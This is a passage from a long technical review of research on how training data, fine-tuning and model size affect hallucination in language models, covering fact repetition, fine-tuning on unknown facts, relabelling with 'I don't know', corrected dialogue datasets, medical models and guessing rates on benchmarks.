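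The accuracy results support the same conclusion. The paper says the method reduces hallucination without compromising accuracy, and prompted accuracy did end close to its level before the repetition began. But without repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, so a user asking about a particular person would have got slightly more accurate answers from the ordinary model.

### The opposite result in GPT-2

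The benefit also depended on the type of model. T5 models read the whole input in both directions before they write, while GPT-2 models, like the models behind current chatbots, process text from left to right.

| When the examples were repeated | T5-Small and T5-Large | GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Early in fine-tuning | Little or no effect | Hallucination fell by 8–10% |
| Late in fine-tuning | Hallucination fell | Hallucination rose |
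| Both | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by much less than the 40% reported in the paper's abstract. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs learn differently from uneven data because of how they use attention, but they did not test this. If overconfidence on a few facts were enough to reduce hallucination, late repetition should have reduced it in GPT-2 too.

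The researchers advise developers to choose the timing according to the type of model. This is sensible, but four small models from two families, all first released in 2019, are weak evidence for advice about current ones. They also make the plausible but untested prediction that repeating monofacts would work better than repeating random examples, which wastes effort on facts that are already common.

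### Repeated facts and repeated documents

Miao and Kearns say that their findings challenge universal deduplication, and they do show that removing every repetition is not always the best policy. Even without extra copies, T5-Small learned faster and hallucinated less when its training data had a lower monofact rate, which also supports this conclusion. The biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, Zucchet and colleagues, and Lu and Zhang support it more strongly, because a model usually fails to learn a fact that appears only a few times in its training data.

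However, most repeated facts survive deduplication, which removes repeated documents. If a hundred journalists each write their own article about an election, all hundred articles naming the winner remain after deduplication. The removed copies are often pages such as the flight advertisements in C4, which nobody chose for accuracy or usefulness. Miao and Kearns repeated a controlled share of short, true biographies during fine-tuning. They did not compare a deduplicated web corpus with the original, and their results do not justify keeping accidental copies, which can make a model worse at predicting text.

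Deliberate repetition has risks. Repeating a false statement can entrench the error in the model, as it did in Raunak and colleagues' translation experiments. Miao and Kearns warn that too much repetition could weaken skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' materials experiments, repetition reduced discoveries when monofacts were common.

A developer can also delete the copies of a page and still repeat its facts many times in different words. Models answered questions about a biography far better when its 540 repetitions in training were spread over five shuffled versions than when all 540 used the same version.

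## Fine-tuning on facts the model has not seen

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model on questions and answers about their own products or rules to try to fill gaps in its knowledge. This can make the model less truthful even if every answer is true. Suppose one example asks where Henrika Solvander was born and gives the answer "Turku", which the model did not learn in pretraining. The quickest way to reduce the training loss is then to make city names in general more likely after questions about birthplaces, which rewards the model for naming a place without knowing the right one.

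Researchers had often conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts it has not seen trains it to make up facts. Experiments since 2024 have found that this fine-tuning can cause models to make mistakes about facts they used to get right and to confidently answer questions about things they never learned.

### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied mainly the first kind of harm. They used a Google model, PaLM 2-M, and short questions such as "Where did Connee Boswell die?" Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and recorded both its most likely answer and some randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

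- Highly known: the most likely answer was always right.
- Maybe known: the most likely answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: the most likely answer was never right, but a sampled one sometimes was.
- Unknown: no answer was right.

Calderon and colleagues found that models can fail to recall facts they have stored, so the model may already have stored some of the "unknown" facts.

The researchers built fine-tuning sets of equal size in which the share of unknown examples ranged from none to all. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. When its accuracy on separate test questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest, and test accuracy fell. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy (in per cent):

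accuracy = 36.6 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the whole set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect was about a third as large on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set.

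Fine-tuning on one group at a time shows where the losses occurred.

| Fine-tuned only on | All test questions: peak | All test questions: end | Highly known questions: peak | Highly known questions: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

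After learning a full set of unknown facts, the model failed on more than four in ten questions that it had previously answered correctly every time.

Stopping early helps because the model learns how to answer this type of question from the known examples within a few passes, before it has learned many of the unknown ones. Filtering out the unknown examples makes it less important when training stops, because it prevented most of the later decline in accuracy, though it barely changed the peak. Neither remedy helps a developer who wants to teach the model those facts.

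### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model reduces its penalty on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples by learning a "blind guess", the mix of answers that works best across all of them, whatever the question. The model then answers from the same mix when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

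Researchers tested how unfamiliar training examples affect a model's answers by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the right answers to the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were always B or C. Both models gave the highest probability to the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

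Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 under one rule and 0 under another. A blind guess among four options scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining under the first rule but worse under the second. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed under the first rule and abstained under the second.

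### Changing "Turku" to "I don't know"

If models imitate the answers attached to unfamiliar examples, developers can change those answers in the fine-tuning data. Kang and colleagues did this with questions from TriviaQA. To apply their method to the question of where Solvander was born, a developer gives the base model a few worked examples, asks the question and samples 12 answers. If all 12 are wrong, the question counts as unfamiliar, and the developer replaces the label "Turku" with "I don't know".

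Suppose the set contains 100 unfamiliar questions about birthplaces, and 30 of the true answers are "Stockholm". With the original labels, the best prediction without the facts gives Stockholm a probability of 0.3, and a model that picks the most likely city will answer "Stockholm" for unfamiliar people. After relabelling, all 100 examples have the answer "I don't know", so that becomes the best prediction. The model should then give the same answer for an equally obscure person who was not in the set.

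The "I don't know" labels have to be attached to unfamiliar questions. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the same number of these labels to randomly chosen examples. The model trained on those examples abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling the unknown facts with "I don't know", using a set that was half unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The guessing rate therefore dropped from 100% to about 35%. Most users would probably accept losing some correct answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones. However, the labels suit only the model the developer tested. A more knowledgeable model trained on them would learn to answer "I don't know" to questions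 it could answer correctly.

Relabelling is harder for long answers, such as biographies, because someone has to remove the unfamiliar details and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the facts in each answer. The scoring model is also unreliable on unfamiliar claims. If its unfamiliar training examples mostly had high scores, it will give high scores to unfamiliar claims that are false. Training it on answers from the same base model, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly wrong, led it to score such claims lower. With this scoring model, 64% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 53% with an ordinary scoring model and 47% without reinforcement learning.

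### Tests on newer models

Each of these studies used a single model from 2023, either PaLM 2-M or Llama 2 7B. Later work has found that several newer model families also lose accuracy on facts they already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

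Larger models are also affected. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models on 1,920 questions for a single pass. They averaged accuracy over five groups of test questions, from unknown to well known. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on unknown facts and 57.5% after training on facts it knew moderately well. Llama 3 70B scored 40.8% and 54.9%, respectively. Moderately known facts were also the best training material for PaLM 2-M.

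The share of new facts within each type also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of invented people. When all the examples of one type, such as universities, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Including some known examples of that type made the drop smaller. The models' attention to the person's name also fell after they learned new facts, which would make them rely more on the wording of the question.

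When examples of known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples throughout the training data helped less.

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to teach a model new facts with much less damage to the facts it already knows. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on the new facts, adding a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. With this method, called self-distillation, the model lost 2 points on known facts instead of about 15, and it learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

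Their test on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does less harm. Accuracy on known facts ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, though 7.4 points below the highest level in any run.

### Lost facts or lost access

A model that stops giving a right answer may have lost the fact or only the ability to produce it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. When they did the same at the end of the fine-tuning, it still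 answered 96% correctly. Retraining on one half could not have taught the model arbitrary facts about the other, so nearly all the facts must have survived.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that some of this loss can reverse without training on any old examples. If the new answers come from a limited set, training first shifts the model's representations of all facts in the same direction, towards those answers. The model can then no longer retrieve old facts that have other answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift hinders it, and further training partly reverses the shift. But smaller changes to the representations of individual facts keep accumulating and cause a slow, lasting loss.

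OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the part of the weight update shared across facts stays useful. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases. Ye and colleagues got a similar result with a cruder method. After training Llama 3 8B on unknown facts, they reset the 20% of parameters that had changed most, which raised its score from 45.0% to 54.8%.

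Kaplan and colleagues asked why learning new facts disturbs old ones. They taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but training on the coded places never lowered it by more than 4. Limited storage cannot easily explain this difference, and neither can a general habit of guessing, since both sets consisted entirely of unknown facts. New facts seem to interfere mainly with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This result does not refute Kang's account, which concerns questions the model could never answer.

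Some apparent forgetting is a change in the wording or format of answers, not hallucination. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, and its TriviaQA score fell from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77% of cases, the fine-tuned model's answer was too wordy or in the wrong format for a test that required an exact match. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same answer format in training and testing, and they still found large losses.

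### Adding company or specialist facts

A company that wants a chatbot to know its 5,000 products should usually keep the facts in documents that the model can search, and use fine-tuning to teach it the form and tone of its answers. Retrieval also helped most with rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning long enough to store the catalogue could damage the model's other knowledge, and stopping early leaves much of the catalogue unlearned. If Kaplan's results carry over, training on products with invented, name-like brands would do more harm than training on products known by code numbers.

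If the facts must go into the model, the developer should first test which ones it already knows, and set aside some other questions that it answers correctly. A falling score on those questions suggests that the model is losing old knowledge, which ordinary tests of the new material will not show. Mixing in known facts helps, though Zucchet and colleagues found that replaying old material only partly prevented the loss. Mixing may protect mainly the facts that are included. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model fine-tuned to match biological terms with their identifiers was 90% less likely to lose a known pair if that pair was in the training set, although the model knew only 43 pairs at the start.

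Training a model on specialist data does not always make its answers in that field more reliable. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific models with the general models they were built from. The scientific models were less factual overall and used more assertive language, although the results for factual accuracy varied between pairs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on unknown facts, because the models' training differed in many other ways.

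## Cleaned, rewritten and specialised training data

Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested scientific models trained on text most people would call high-quality, and these models still did worse. "Better data" can mean removing unsupported statements, removing popular falsehoods, restating true facts in more ways or adding text from one field. Each change acts on different errors, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. None can remove every error, because even a corpus without falsehoods lacks some facts, and a model may guess at them.

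### Unsupported claims in training conversations

Some dialogue models learn from conversations written by paid online workers. In the dataset Wizard of Wikipedia, one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies using a snippet from Wikipedia. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked whether the replies in this dataset and two similar ones kept to their snippets. Two linguists judged samples of 200 replies. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the snippet did not fully support it, even if it was true.

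The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset. GPT-2 was a general language model, DoHA processed the snippet separately from the conversation, and CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with added signals that steered it towards supported statements.

| Replies with unsupported content | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
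| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

All the models except CTRL produced unsupported content more often than the people they learned from. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the difference was larger for wholly unsupported replies than for the totals. These made up 19.7% of the human replies and 66.0% of GPT-2's. Another 42.3% of the human replies mixed supported and unsupported content. However, 42% of CTRL's replies on that dataset were faithful to the snippet but did not fit the conversation, mostly because CTRL copied large parts of the snippet.

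Many of the human "hallucinations" were probably true, since more than half were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A worker who wrote "I absolutely love to surf" while playing the wizard may well have loved surfing, but the statement is false of a program that learns to give the same reply.

Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why models amplify the problem, including noisy examples and habits from pretraining, but did not test them. Their method of generating text may also have contributed. At each step, it chose only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities added up to at least 60%. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.62 to a word that begins a personal remark and 0.38 to one that begins a fact from the snippet. The first word alone exceeds 60%, so the model will always make the personal remark. A habit found in 62% of the training replies could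 then appear in all of the model's replies.

### Training on corrected conversations

A second team with the same lead author (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022, *FaithDial*) hired workers to correct 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers rewrote bad replies because deleting them would have left conversations that made no sense. They changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In the corrected version, when the user asks whether the wizard surfs, the wizard says it is a bot and offers a fact about surfing. If the snippet doesn't contain the answer to a question, the wizard says so. In a check of 500 corrected replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset.

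Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the language model T5 after it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2% after it was trained on the corrected ones. An automatic checker measured a much larger drop, from 46.5% to 4.3%. The human ratings are more trustworthy because the checker was trained with corrected replies as good examples and original ones as bad examples, so it may have rewarded the style of the corrected set as well as its accuracy.

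The corrected set was about a third as large as the original, so quality mattered more than quantity here. The benefit extended to other datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies after training on the corrected conversations, compared with 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%.

About 5.6% of the corrected replies contained hallucinations, but the model trained on them hallucinated about four times as often. The researchers also achieved part of the improvement without any human editing. When they trained on the original conversations but ignored the examples with the highest training penalty, the rate fell from 55.8% to 42.5%, about two fifths of the gain from the corrected set.

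The corrected data also taught models to admit ignorance. The best model trained on this data responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

These results concern how faithful a model is to a text it is given. A model could learn to add nothing to a snippet and still get a person's birthday wrong when asked a closed-book question.

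### Popular falsehoods

Some false statements are common in a corpus because many people believe them. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

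The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%. Within most model families, the largest model was the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo model, for example, scored 17 points below a model one-sixtieth its size. The researchers thought this was mainly because larger models are better at predicting their training text, including the mistakes people commonly make. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the phrasing probably didn't cause the lower scores.

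The test favoured small models in one respect. It counted any answer without a false statement as truthful, including uninformative ones such as "No comment" and "You smash a mirror". Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where small models could not benefit from giving uninformative answers. The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently got right. This selection cannot directly explain why larger models did worse in the other model families.

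The trend towards less truthful answers in larger models has not held generally. An appendix to the paper reports results for newer systems from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which did better because of changes other than size alone but remained well below the human score. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues also cites evidence that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions. The 2021 result is best read as a finding about models trained mainly to imitate web text, and it is no reason to think that a larger chatbot today is less truthful.

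None of this tests the effect of removing popular falsehoods from a corpus. The researchers did not change the training data, and they recommended fine-tuning with objectives other than imitation. Removing falsehoods would be difficult because an article that debunks the mirror superstition has to mention it, so a filter that searched for the superstition could also delete the correction.

Prompts also had a limited effect. An encouraging prompt made GPT-3 more truthful, but the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from answers that avoided the question. That is still an improvement for a user who might otherwise follow bad medical advice.

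### Study material generated by the model

Removing false text does not teach a model a fact it has failed to learn. The biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that stating each fact in several forms could do so. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, applied this idea to real documents and let the model choose the forms.

In Active Reading, the model first proposes strategies for studying a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or writing questions. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the resulting texts become training data. In one version, the prompt also specifies the kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition.

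The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on material from two sets of documents. The first was Wikipedia pages containing the answers to 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The second was company financial reports, and the figures below for this set are for questions that mainly require finding information in the reports. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words.

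| Training material | SimpleQA questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Lin and colleagues say that mainstream models have usually seen Wikipedia pages several times in pretraining, yet the original model answered only 7.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. After training with Active Reading, it did as well as the same model given the relevant page. On the financial questions, the model still did much better when it was given the document.

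Active Reading's extra gain probably came from more varied text, which agrees with the biography experiments. Its texts about any one document had fewer phrases in common than the generated questions and answers did. The gain did not come from including more of the answers, since the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the 100 questions checked.

Four billion words is about 1.2 million for each test question, and the researchers chose documents they knew contained the answers, whereas a developer rarely knows what users will ask. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages, increasing the set to 4 and 16 times its original size, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Some of the errors in these larger experiments were plausible confusions. For example, one model answered that Geoffrey Hinton received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but he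 won it in a different year. Accuracy recovered when the researchers made larger adjustments to the model at each training step and mixed in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text.

With those changes, they applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles, or about 170,000 per article. The model trained on this text four times, along with an equal amount of ordinary text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training alone took about 4 × 10²³ operations.

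The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, scored 17.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9%. WikiExpert's scores on more ordinary trivia rose by only 2 to 4 points, and its scores fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test.

Whether WikiExpert hallucinates less depends on how often it abstains, rather than answering wrongly, on the three quarters of SimpleQA questions it doesn't get right. The paper reports accuracy but does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. If both models always answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 92.7% to 76.5%, but the guessing rate stayed at 100%.

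The study material could also introduce errors, because the model that writes it may hallucinate. The researchers checked whether the generated text contained the right answers, but did not check it for false statements. A false date that appeared in a timeline, a quiz and a summary would be repeated in different formats, which helps a model learn it.

### Textbook-like data and rare facts

Microsoft's Phi models use generated text for another purpose, to make reasoning easier to learn. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining relied heavily on synthetic data that presents material in small, ordered steps. Filtered web pages and other human-written text supplemented this data and served as starting points for generating it. Lin and colleagues report that teaching knowledge was explicitly not a goal of this line of work and that the Phi models do poorly on knowledge.

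A filter that favours clear explanations could produce that result. It would probably keep a lesson on how glass is made and discard the newsletter that mentions where Henrika Solvander was born. If 40 web pages state a fact and a filter keeps one page in ten, about four statements of the fact remain. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

Filtering can also help a model learn the facts that remain. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored far less useful knowledge when most of the training text was junk. Removing flight advertisements probably brings both benefits, but removing dull, accurate local records sacrifices rare facts to make room for others. The right balance depends on how the model will be used. A model that solves equations or can search for facts needs to memorise fewer facts than one that answers closed-book questions.

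Phi models differ from others in several ways besides filtering, so filtering may not be the cause of their weakness. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the unfiltered corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then compare their answers about common and rare facts. WikiExpert provides evidence of the opposite trade-off, since it gained knowledge of obscure facts but got worse at mathematics and programming.

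### Medical models and their general rivals

Specialising a model means training it on more text from one field. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model also from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

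This is a poor test of medical training because the general and medical models differed in size and were built from different base models. The general models included some of the largest commercial systems of the time. The medical models that the paper describes include MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, which developers built from Meta's much smaller and older Llama models. A weak base model could score badly even if medical training had improved it.

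Comparing each medical model with its own base removes both differences. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and co-authors, 2024) did this for seven medical language models, choosing the best prompts for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and statistically tied in the rest. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared ten models and found a similar pattern for questions about clinical notes, with the medical versions better in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%. Both studies measured accuracy on medical questions, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

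A newer comparison favours specialisation. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, the general model of the same size from which Google built it. Three physicians rated each answer to 130 open-ended medical questions, and judged 18.5% of Gemma's responses and 15.4% of MedGemma's inaccurate. The difference is about 12 of 390 ratings, and the researchers caution that raters may vary. On the hardest part of MedHallu, a test of telling correct answers from plausible false ones, MedGemma scored 0.50 and Gemma 0.09.

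In the same paper, Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while MedGemma 4B scored 64.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9%. Medical training added about 12 points, but Gemini, a much larger general model, was still about 30 points ahead. MedGemma can therefore hallucinate less than its base model but far more than Gemini. Differences in size and base model could account for most or all of the 25-point gap in the 2025 study.

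More medical text would not fix every error. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations in that study attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. High scores on standard medical tasks also don't guarantee fewer hallucinations. In *MedVH*, a test of models that interpret medical images, the medical models did better than general ones on those tasks but hallucinated more.

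### Matching the data to the error

A developer who wants fewer hallucinations first has to know which kind the model makes.

| Change to the training data | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting unsupported replies | Additions to a supplied text, invented personal experiences | Wrong answers about facts the model never learned |
| Removing popular falsehoods | Myths the model repeats, though this is untested | Invented dates and names, which have no popular source |
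| Restating facts in many forms | Failure to recall facts from the chosen documents | Errors about everything outside those documents |
| Filtering for textbook-like text | Possibly errors of reasoning | Errors about rare facts, which may increase |
| Adding text from one field | Some gaps in that field | Faulty reasoning and the limits of a weak base model |

Only restating the fact would be likely to make a model answer "Turku" when asked where Solvander was born, and only if the developer had thought to include the newsletter. Correcting other documents would still leave the fact mentioned only once. The corrected conversations help in a different way, because they show a speaker admitting that the answer is not available. A model that learned to do this for closed-book questions as well could say that it did not know where she was born.

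## Larger models: what they know and how often they guess

A model can give fewer false answers by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. Making a model larger usually increases what it knows. Size has much less effect on how often it declines, which depends heavily on how developers train and test the model.

### Two scores on one test

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately. For the first version, released in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues had a program write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short answer. For example, models must give the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The researchers tried the questions on models from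 many developers to make sure the set was difficult.

The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a guessing rate of 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining them. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its guessing rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly.

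Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and omits questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, with a main score of 67. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, for a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest guessing rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters, was next at 8%.

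Accuracy on the two versions is not directly comparable, but the second version is harder, so the rise in the top score from 39% to 79% probably understates the progress. Developers could have trained their models on the public questions, but there is little sign that this raised their scores. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Suppose a large model has an accuracy of 80% and a guessing rate of 50%. It gets half of the remaining 20% wrong, which is 10% of all questions. A small model with an accuracy of 30% and a guessing rate of 8% gets 8% of the remaining 70% wrong, or 5.6% of all questions. The small model makes just over half as many errors, but it leaves about 64% of the questions unanswered, and 16% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 11% for the large model. The small model is safer for someone who will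 act on any answer without checking it, but the large one is far more useful to someone who can check.

The guessing rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and declines 9%. If it learns enough to get 80% right and decline only 8%, its guessing rate rises from 57% to 60%, although it makes no more errors. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

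A model that knows very little can also achieve a low rate more easily, because it can decline every question about a subject, whereas a model that knows half the answers has to work out which half. OpenAI, summarising the work by Kalai and colleagues, calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucination. The first AA-Omniscience results, from Jackson and colleagues, support OpenAI's view, since larger models tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better main score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

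### Recall improves with size

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent evidence that larger models know more. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and looked for facts on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. They wrote 1,094 questions about such facts and tested 32 models without search. A model achieved complete recall if it gave every documented answer, and partial recall if it gave only some. It failed if it gave none or added a wrong one.

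| Qwen3.5 model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
| 122 billion | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |

The largest model failed about a tenth as often as the smallest, but it still gave only one side of the disagreement on most questions. The best model tested, Kimi K3, gave a complete answer to only 52.4% of questions. Pan and colleagues found that models tended to give the account that more documents supported, a pattern that resembles overshadowing.

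The test has two limitations as evidence about hallucination. An answer of "I don't know" counted as a failure, just as an invented date did, so the falling failure rate is evidence of better recall but not of less guessing. The facts are also less obscure than the choice of web pages suggests, because the researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources supported each answer.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Li argues that model size matters because arbitrary facts, such as founding years, are hard to compress. A model that can tell a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about 9 bits of information to choose the right year, and better reasoning cannot supply them.

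If this is right, newer models should not know much more than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models with known release dates. At a given size, accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). General ability has improved much faster. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.29 points a month.

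Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The newer Qwen3.6 models failed slightly more often than the Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes. The failure rates were 28.1% against 25.1% for the models with 27 billion parameters, and 23.7% against 23.0% for those with 35 billion.

Li's test also gives no credit for abstaining, and Li notes that refusing often can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points. If newer models decline more often, their scores would not reflect some of their extra knowledge. Size limits how much a model can store, but developers can use the training data to choose which facts it learns. WikiExpert has only 8 billion parameters, but extra training on Wikipedia more than tripled its score on obscure questions.

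### Invented software packages

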